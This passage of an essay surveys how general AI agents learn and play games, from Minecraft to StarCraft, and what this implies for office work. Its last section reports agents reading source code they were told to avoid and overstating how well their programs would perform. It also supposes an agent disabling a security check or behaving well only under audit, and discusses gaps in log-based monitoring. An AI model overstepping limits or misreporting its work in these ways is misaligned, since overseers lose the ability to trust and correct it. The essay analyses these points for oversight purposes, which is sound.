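S is the score and C is the cost of the practice games and the revisions, in thousands of dollars. An agent that rises from 20 to 80 percent for $500 has a plasticity of 60 / 0.5, or 120 points per $1,000. The researchers calculate their main figures from a curve fitted to all the scores, and they stop at the point where the curve has made 90 percent of its rise. Otherwise, an agent that kept practicing after reaching its limit would look less efficient.

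Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most per $1,000, at 298 points, compared with 233 for Claude Opus 5, 57 for Claude Fable 5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable reached the highest level of play, but Sol gained about five times as much per dollar. This contrast is close to Chollet's distinction, except that plasticity doesn't account for prior knowledge and depends on what companies charge for their models.

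Prior knowledge may also explain part of the gains. Chess is among the most written-about games, and a model could use its 20 rounds to write a better chess-playing tool from what it already knew. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of playing from the effect of the extra computing used to build tools. A comparison group with the same time to write tools but no games to learn from would help separate the two.

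The researchers also looked at why agents failed. In chess, agents had at least one relevant tool or note for about 98 percent of their moves after the first round. The weakest learners often didn't use what they had saved, while the better learners did but sometimes made the mistake anyway. The Argon agents resemble the better learners, since more than half of their programs used the counter for stopping old code. But the researchers didn't test Argon, and frequent use of a tool doesn't show how much it improves an agent's play.

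A second NetHack experiment produced larger gains under easier conditions. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a log of everything they had seen and done, which they could search with code. Over five games in a row, agents with the log scored up to 2.2 times as high as agents without it. All five games used the same seed, so an agent could benefit from remembering the dungeon. Singh's agents faced new games every time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 made a clear gain. The Argon team stayed in one world throughout, so at least some of its learning was also of the easier kind, remembering a particular world.

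### Thirty attempts at an obscure board game

Researchers can reduce the role of prior knowledge by choosing a game that few people have written about. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness and completing objectives. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rulebook, a card database and a map, and had them play the opening part of the game up to 30 times. Only the last 20 percent of the attempts counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones. Epoch AI also encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

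None of the three improved, and the models stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human player reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The main problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and expert play about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about 7.7 rounds, compared with about 15 for the expert. The models often chased objectives and ignored the creatures causing the fatigue, and they still hadn't corrected this after 30 attempts.

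The models also experimented too little. Before each attempt, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 broad types of deck. Depending on the model, half to all of the practice attempts used the same type.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which the group considered modest for what was nearly an answer key. It later added a correction reporting that a better guide, with specific step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. This matters for Minecraft because players have published such instructions for years. If a model can follow good instructions but can't work them out itself, it will look much more capable in a popular game than in an obscure one.

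The test used only one expert and models older than Argon, which limits what it can show. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also learned slowly in the board games that Singh and colleagues used, while newer models learned faster. The lack of improvement in Earthborne Rangers may therefore be due more to those particular models than to a limit shared by general models. Tools could also matter, although a few informal trials with code execution and full coding agents brought no significant gain.

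### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests Chollet started, goes further and gives the agent no explanation of what its actions do or how to win. Its public set has 25 small games with six to ten levels each. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. It can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset, but not every game allows every action. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the agent's earlier path, and the agent has to use these ghosts to hold switches open.

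The scoring rewards fast learning. If first-time human players need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes 40 actions where people need 20 gets only 0.25. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that finishes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 percent. The total for a game can't exceed 100 percent, but an agent can make up for a slow level with a fast one.

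NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on the public set when running in AVO, a harness the company had first built for optimizing software. AVO gives the model a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it stops making progress. The agent completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, about 36 per level. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, had reported about 30 percent for the same model.

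NVIDIA warns against crediting the harness with the other 70 points, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and evaluation setups. Fox and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running the same coding agent with and without their searchable log. The log raised the score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model, and by 18.0 on average. Both versions had coding tools, which ARC Prize's reference agents lack. The reference agents also see only the last three to five boards, so better tools and memory could plausibly account for much of the gap in NVIDIA's case too.

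The log contained every board and action, and extra tools for writing notes added little to it. An agent that chooses what to write down can leave out a detail that matters only much later. The Argon agents relied on their own notes, and might have done better with a full, searchable record.

An agent that solves these games about as efficiently as a human has learned something new in a few dozen actions per level, without changing its parameters. AlphaGo Zero's method could not have done this, since it needed millions of games. General knowledge surely helps, because a model that has read about mazes and switches can guess the goal of a new game. Even so, these results are much better evidence than the Minecraft win that a general model can learn an unfamiliar game.

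These results also come from public games, which anyone can study. A developer can adjust a harness after seeing where it fails on them, and the games or their solutions may end up in a later model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 has semi-private and fully private sets to guard against this. NVIDIA reported no score on either, so its 100 percent on the public set doesn't measure how the agent would do on games its developers had never seen.

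## What the change implies for general-purpose agents

Programs like AlphaGo are still much stronger at their own games than general models that choose each move themselves, even models that can finish Minecraft and solve unfamiliar puzzle games. However, general models have become good at writing game-playing programs.

### General models at chess, Go and StarCraft II

The case that general models are replacing specialists rests on the range of tasks one model can do. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents mastery of many different games as evidence that a system has many different abilities. AlphaGo could play only Go, while Argon has now played both Minecraft and chess.

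Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, which runs Game Arena, a platform for AI competitions, with Kaggle. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models play chess on the platform without tools. A model receives the position and earlier moves as text and must name a legal move without being given a list. If it fails four times, it loses the game. Each pair of models played 40 games. Of the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1,325 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. The scale gives the weakest model 0 points, so these scores are not comparable with human ratings.

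A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* (2026), uses the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. The table shows some of the leaderboard's ratings from mid-November. "High" and "medium" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2,124 | 1,845–2,403 | 6 |
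| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2,025 | 1,902–2,148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 |
| Program that moves at random | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 223–468 | 48 |

The leaderboard estimates that Argon's two ratings correspond to about 1,990 and 1,810 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a good club player, while the grandmaster title requires 2,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,806 should score

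1 / (1 + 10^(694/400)) ≈ 0.018

against a player rated 2,500, or about two points in a hundred games. The best chess programs are stronger than any grandmaster.

According to Kelly, the gap exists because Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, whereas a language model relies on recognizing patterns. In this respect the language model resembles AlphaGo's policy network playing without search, which was weaker than the best Go programs of its time.

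Still, general models have improved greatly since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025 and rated below a program that moves at random. Illegal moves probably explain much of that low rating. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they caused 78 percent of the sister model Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena's chess competition.

Murphy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds that Gemini 2.5 Pro made illegal moves even though its training data included material dedicated to chess. So at least one general model from Google had some game-specific training, and its chess results didn't come purely from general ability. This is a reason not to assume that a general model has had no such training, though it doesn't show that Google trained Argon specifically for Minecraft.

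Tools help general-purpose agents. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the strongest models wrote Python tools and learned to use them to beat a restricted version of the chess engine Stockfish more than half the time.

There is much less evidence about Go. Nobody appears to have published full-size games between a current general model and a strong Go program. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) tested language models on choosing moves in Go positions. The general models scored well below a KataGo network that imitates beginners, which chose correctly 67.4 percent of the time. A language model the researchers trained on Go scored 88.6 percent, slightly more than a network imitating the highest amateur rank.

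This result favors specialized models, since their advantage came from training on Go. But the general models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Choosing good individual moves is also easier than winning whole games, as AlphaGo's imitation network showed.

StarCraft II adds time pressure because the game keeps running while a model works out its response. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by dividing the work between two models, neither of which they trained for the game. A fast model called JEV picks actions from a list, typically responding in 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, which is too slow for this, sets a plan about once a minute.

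The plan matters because the player has to save up for some purchases. A new base costs 400 minerals and a basic soldier 100. The list contains only what the player can afford, so if a model keeps buying soldiers, the base never appears on it. JEV playing alone did this and failed to beat an easy opponent in 20 minutes. With Astra's plan, the harness could reserve minerals for the base. The pair won all four games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest of them, at about $3.71 per game. It lost to an opponent that could see more of the map than the rules allow.

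Four wins are too few to estimate a win rate, and the opponent isn't very strong by AlphaStar's standards. When trained only by imitation, AlphaStar's network beat the strongest non-cheating opponent in 96 percent of games. In a separate test, JEV and Astra won only 7 of 105 small battles, where quick control of individual units matters most.

A general model has not replaced the specialist as the strongest player in any of the three games. But it can make a specialist unnecessary where moderate skill is enough, which may be true of most tasks for which nobody would pay to train a system like AlphaStar.

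### Language models that write the player

Murphy's alternative to having a general model choose every move is to have it write a simulator of the game, called a code world model. A tree search like AlphaGo's then uses the simulator to choose the moves.

The language model starts with the rules in ordinary language and records of some games. It writes a function F that takes a position s and a move a and returns the next position:

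s_new = F(s, a)

The tests come from the records. If a tic-tac-toe record shows an X in the center after a certain move, F has to put an X there too. When a test fails, the language model reads the error and revises the code. The system keeps the earlier versions and decides which to revise next, favoring those that pass many tests but sometimes choosing others.

Once F works, the search can use it to try out moves. The language model also writes several functions that estimate who is ahead, and the search uses whichever one wins a tournament between them. The finished player has the same main parts as AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a search and a way to judge positions. But AlphaGo Zero's programmers wrote the rules themselves, and the program needed millions of games to learn to judge positions. Unlike MuZero's learned predictions, F is ordinary code, so a person can read it and find mistakes.

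Hidden information makes this much harder. In a card game, the language model also has to write a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. The system checks a guess by replaying the game with those cards and testing whether the player would have seen the same things. Murphy reports that gin rummy was too difficult for this method. When the game records also left out the hidden cards, the language model needed hundreds of attempts to get the code right.

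A simpler use of code is to check moves before the language model plays them. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a legal chess move only 84 percent of the time in one of Murphy's tests. If an illegal move loses the game and each move is independent, its chance of getting through 40 moves is

0.84^40 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Gemini then wrote checking programs for 145 games, and these stopped every illegal move in the test. With the checks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. It gained this advantage without learning anything about strategy.

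Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, went further and had general models write complete players. An agent received a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file. It could experiment without a time limit. The researchers then tested the finished program on maps or worlds the agent had not seen, and the program had to play without calling the language model.

In StarCraft II, GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, and they won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games. It wrote another three to play the strongest opponent overall, which does cheat, and these won 16, 5 and 12 of 16. Claude Fable 5's programs won no games against the cheating opponent. In the strategy game Civilization, each of Astra's three programs for one-on-one games at normal difficulty won all 16 games.

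The programs are specialists, since each plays one game, but a general model made them. No human opponents took part, so it isn't clear how the programs would do on the ladder where AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. Their results depended heavily on the opponent they had practiced against. Those written for the strongest fair opponent won at most one of six games against the cheating one.

General models can also build specialists that learn through self-play. Huang and Xiao cite a 2026 paper by Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan in which coding agents set up AlphaZero-style self-play for Connect Four and trained a player comparable to an existing solver. Connect Four is a much smaller game than Go, but the agents did the kind of work that DeepMind's researchers did for AlphaGo Zero.

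A language model can also use an existing specialist. Researchers at Princeton connected a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The combined model, Queen, chooses moves and explains them in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2,697 for Queen and 2,987 for the chess network alone. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Its rating of 514 shows little beyond those losses, because the weakest opponent listed in the researchers' paper, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), is rated 1,978. The chess network supplied nearly all of Queen's skill, and adding explanations lowered the rating by about 290 points.

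In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested how much ready-made code helps an agent play NetHack. They gave 14 language models either the game's basic commands or 78 programs for activities such as exploring and fighting. The programs nearly tripled the models' average progress and cut the cost of a game by 86 percent, because one decision could cover many steps.

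People had written these programs, which didn't cover everything. When a guard told one agent to drop its gold, none of the programs could do it. An agent that had both programs and basic commands dropped the gold step by step and then went back to exploring. Even with the programs, the models averaged only 2 percent on a scale of progress through the game. These models were weaker than Astra, which won NetHack with tools of its own, so good tools are evidently not enough without a capable model.

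This prediction has the best support of those about general models and specialists. The Minecraft run partly fits it. The Argon agents wrote every program themselves, but each program covered only about a minute of play, and none could play Minecraft on its own.

### Experience and human knowledge

Astra could build its StarCraft programs only by testing them in the game. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that experience of this kind will become the main source of progress in AI.

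Their starting point is that a model trained on human writing learns what people already know. In some fields, developers have used up most of the high-quality material, and it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A model that learns from human ratings has a similar limit because it won't learn to prefer an idea the raters don't appreciate. AlphaGo's move 37 is the standard example of an idea that human judgment would have rejected.

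Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn continuously from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world where possible. For example, a health assistant could learn from changes in a user's resting heart rate instead of someone's opinion of its advice. Their main evidence beyond games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and produced about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

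The experiments by Huang and Xiao support part of the argument. One of their games was a dungeon game they wrote and never published, so no model could have read about it. When models had to write a program to play without trying the game first, even the best averaged no more than 27 percent success. Access to the game raised success by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, and Astra's programs won 470 of 480 test games.

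But Astra's parameters did not change. It learned by running experiments and rewriting code, and it usually finished within about an hour. AlphaGo Zero's kind of learning is therefore not the only way to improve with experience, though it may still have a higher limit. The strongest models in Huang and Xiao's dungeon game made 90% of their progress in the first 25% to 40% of a session and then leveled off, partly because some were close to a perfect score. AlphaGo Zero was still improving after weeks of training, long after it had passed every human player.

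Changing the parameters also helped in NetHack. Cupiał and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, with the ready-made programs as its actions. Its score rose from 216 to 675. When the model first imitated games played by a larger model, the same training raised its score to 1,016. The original AlphaGo was also trained by imitation and then by practice.

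The two approaches overlap more than the essay's title suggests. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train general models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. These models learn from both human writing and their own attempts, so their successes cannot show which matters more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier disagreed about how much AlphaGo Zero's success proved about general methods. They had argued since 2008 about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought a capable system would need many separate tools and much accumulated knowledge.

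In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. Its design was also simpler than those of earlier versions. If reliance on human knowledge was supposed to slow AI down, it did not do so here. Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly a single laboratory had pulled ahead.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science had produced simple, general tools before. Methods for sorting lists, for example, outperform people in many fields, but nobody considers them general intelligence. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool of this kind but doubted it was close to the last one needed for general intelligence.

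Hanson has turned out to be closer to right about AlphaGo Zero itself. Its method did not carry over to StarCraft, where AlphaStar without human data lost to weak built-in opponents, or to Minecraft, where OpenAI's program earned almost no reward when it practiced from random parameters. The Argon agents succeeded with a huge amount of human knowledge and with tools that other people had written, such as Mineflayer.

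Yudkowsky's broader expectation, that a few general methods would work across many fields, has held up better. The same kind of language model now plays Minecraft, writes StarCraft programs and does office work, whereas Hanson's view suggests a different set of tools for each task. The model took in the accumulated knowledge through one training process. Neither of them described this combination of a general method and accumulated knowledge in 2017, so it is hard to say who was right.

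### From Minecraft to software and office work

Faldor and colleagues suggest that the run has practical relevance because complex software and business tasks need the same long stretches of programming and the same coordination between agents. They add that, to work reliably alongside people, agents must be able to recover from failure and pursue a goal for more than a day.

The agents' work resembled software development. They read documentation, wrote code, repaired it when it failed and left notes for one another, using the tools they would use for any programming job. But the run's length is weaker evidence of their ability than it seems, since an agent can spend a day on a task because the task is hard or because the agent is slow at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI testing organization METR, measures a task's length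 by how long it takes a skilled person. By that standard, defeating the dragon is not a 27-hour task, because an experienced player needs far less time.

Minecraft also tells players when they have failed. A dead player reappears at its bed, and a dead dragon produces a message in the server's log. A mistake in a financial report can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and it catches a share d of its errors. The chance that it finishes without an uncaught error is

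(1 − e · (1 − d))^n

An agent that makes an error on 2 percent of steps and catches 90 percent of its errors will finish a 100-step task with no uncaught errors 82 percent of the time. If it catches only half of them, that falls to 37 percent. So an agent that does well when every failure is obvious may do much worse when it has to find its own mistakes.

Huang and Xiao's study measured how well agents check their work. In one Civilization session, five groups of settlers disappeared soon after the agent's program had trained them. The agent attributed the losses to enemy attacks and twice added guards, which didn't help. It then found a line in the log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, changed the program and confirmed that the fix worked. The agent diagnosed this one problem well, but the finished program won only 2 of 16 games.

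An agent could also keep working without making progress. One GPT-5.6 Sol session lasted about 190 hours, longer than the whole Minecraft run, and used 50,000 tool calls. It ended only when the researchers stopped it, and its program won none of its 16 test games. Programs from two other sessions with the same model and task won 12 and 16.

Most agents were also careless at the end. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent ended itself, its final check included no new test cases. Of 21 final claims about how well a program would do, 18 were too optimistic.

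As a remedy, the researchers paused sessions, made two copies of each, and gave one copy fresh test cases. With Claude Fable 5, the copy given fresh cases produced better programs in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear gain, perhaps because its programs were already close to perfect. People who use agents for long tasks could similarly hold back some tests and supply them late in the work.

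The most direct evidence on office work is discouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A model can be very useful without meeting that standard, and the tasks came from a single organization. But these models are newer than the one that beat Minecraft, so a day-long success in a game doesn't guarantee acceptable work in an office.

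The claim about teamwork has the least support. DeepMind didn't test one agent working alone for comparison, and business teams seldom consist of four copies of one worker with the same knowledge and blind spots. The Minecraft run is modest evidence that the skills carry over to long programming tasks with clear feedback, but very weak evidence that they carry over to work in which someone has to judge whether the result is any good.

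### What a general agent can do besides play

AlphaGo's policy network has 361 possible outputs, one for each point on the board, so the worst it can do is lose a game of Go. An Argon agent outputs text, including programs and commands for a computer. DeepMind restricted what the programs inside the game could do, but each agent still had a command line, files and web search on its own cloud machine.

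AlphaGo needed new training to pursue any goal other than winning at Go. An Argon agent takes its goal from a few sentences, so anyone with access to the model can give it a different one. That makes the agent useful but also easier to misuse.

Instructions written in sentences also leave room for interpretation. The agents could use any means within the rules of survival mode but were not allowed to exploit flaws in the environment. Their deliberate jumps into the void to reset the dragon were a borderline case. Faldor and colleagues treat the jumps as a legitimate shortcut because human players use them, which seems reasonable. But the agents had to judge for themselves whether a clever use of the game counted as an exploit. An agent working in a company's computer system might similarly have to decide whether to switch off a security check that is blocking its task.

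General agents don't always respect such limits. In Huang and Xiao's dungeon game, the instructions discouraged agents from reading the game's source code, but agents with file access still read it in 30 of 292 sessions, or about one in ten. Reading the code didn't measurably improve their results.

On the other hand, people can follow what a general agent does. A programmer can read most of the Argon agents' programs and chat messages, and can trace auratian's false announcement to the faulty program behind it. Researchers can't find the reason for a move in AlphaGo's parameters, and KataGo's weakness to ring attacks stayed hidden until another program found it.

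A record helps only if someone examines it. DeepMind's researchers read a sample of the logs by hand. If five programs contained something improper and the researchers read a random tenth of all the programs, they would have about a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of missing all five. The Observer followed the whole session, but it ran on the same model as the players.

Even someone who read the whole record would learn mainly what the agents did. Huang and Xiao note that companies hide most of the strongest models' reasoning, so they could audit the agents' behavior but not their reasoning. An agent that behaved well because it expected an audit would leave the same record as one that behaved well for better reasons.

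Games give researchers a fairly safe place to look for such differences. Kelly describes how Game Arena uses Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest, to test how well models deceive and detect deception. A model that lies in Werewolf is following the rules, so the game can measure its ability to deceive but gives little evidence of whether it would deceive in ordinary work.

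Having a general model write a specialist can also reduce the risk. Once Astra finishes a StarCraft program, the program plays on its own. People can read the finished program, test it and run it with access only to the game. The model still needs its wider powers while it writes the program, so it needs the closest supervision then. This approach wouldn't suit a job that keeps changing, where the agent must keep writing new code, as the Argon team did for 27 hours.
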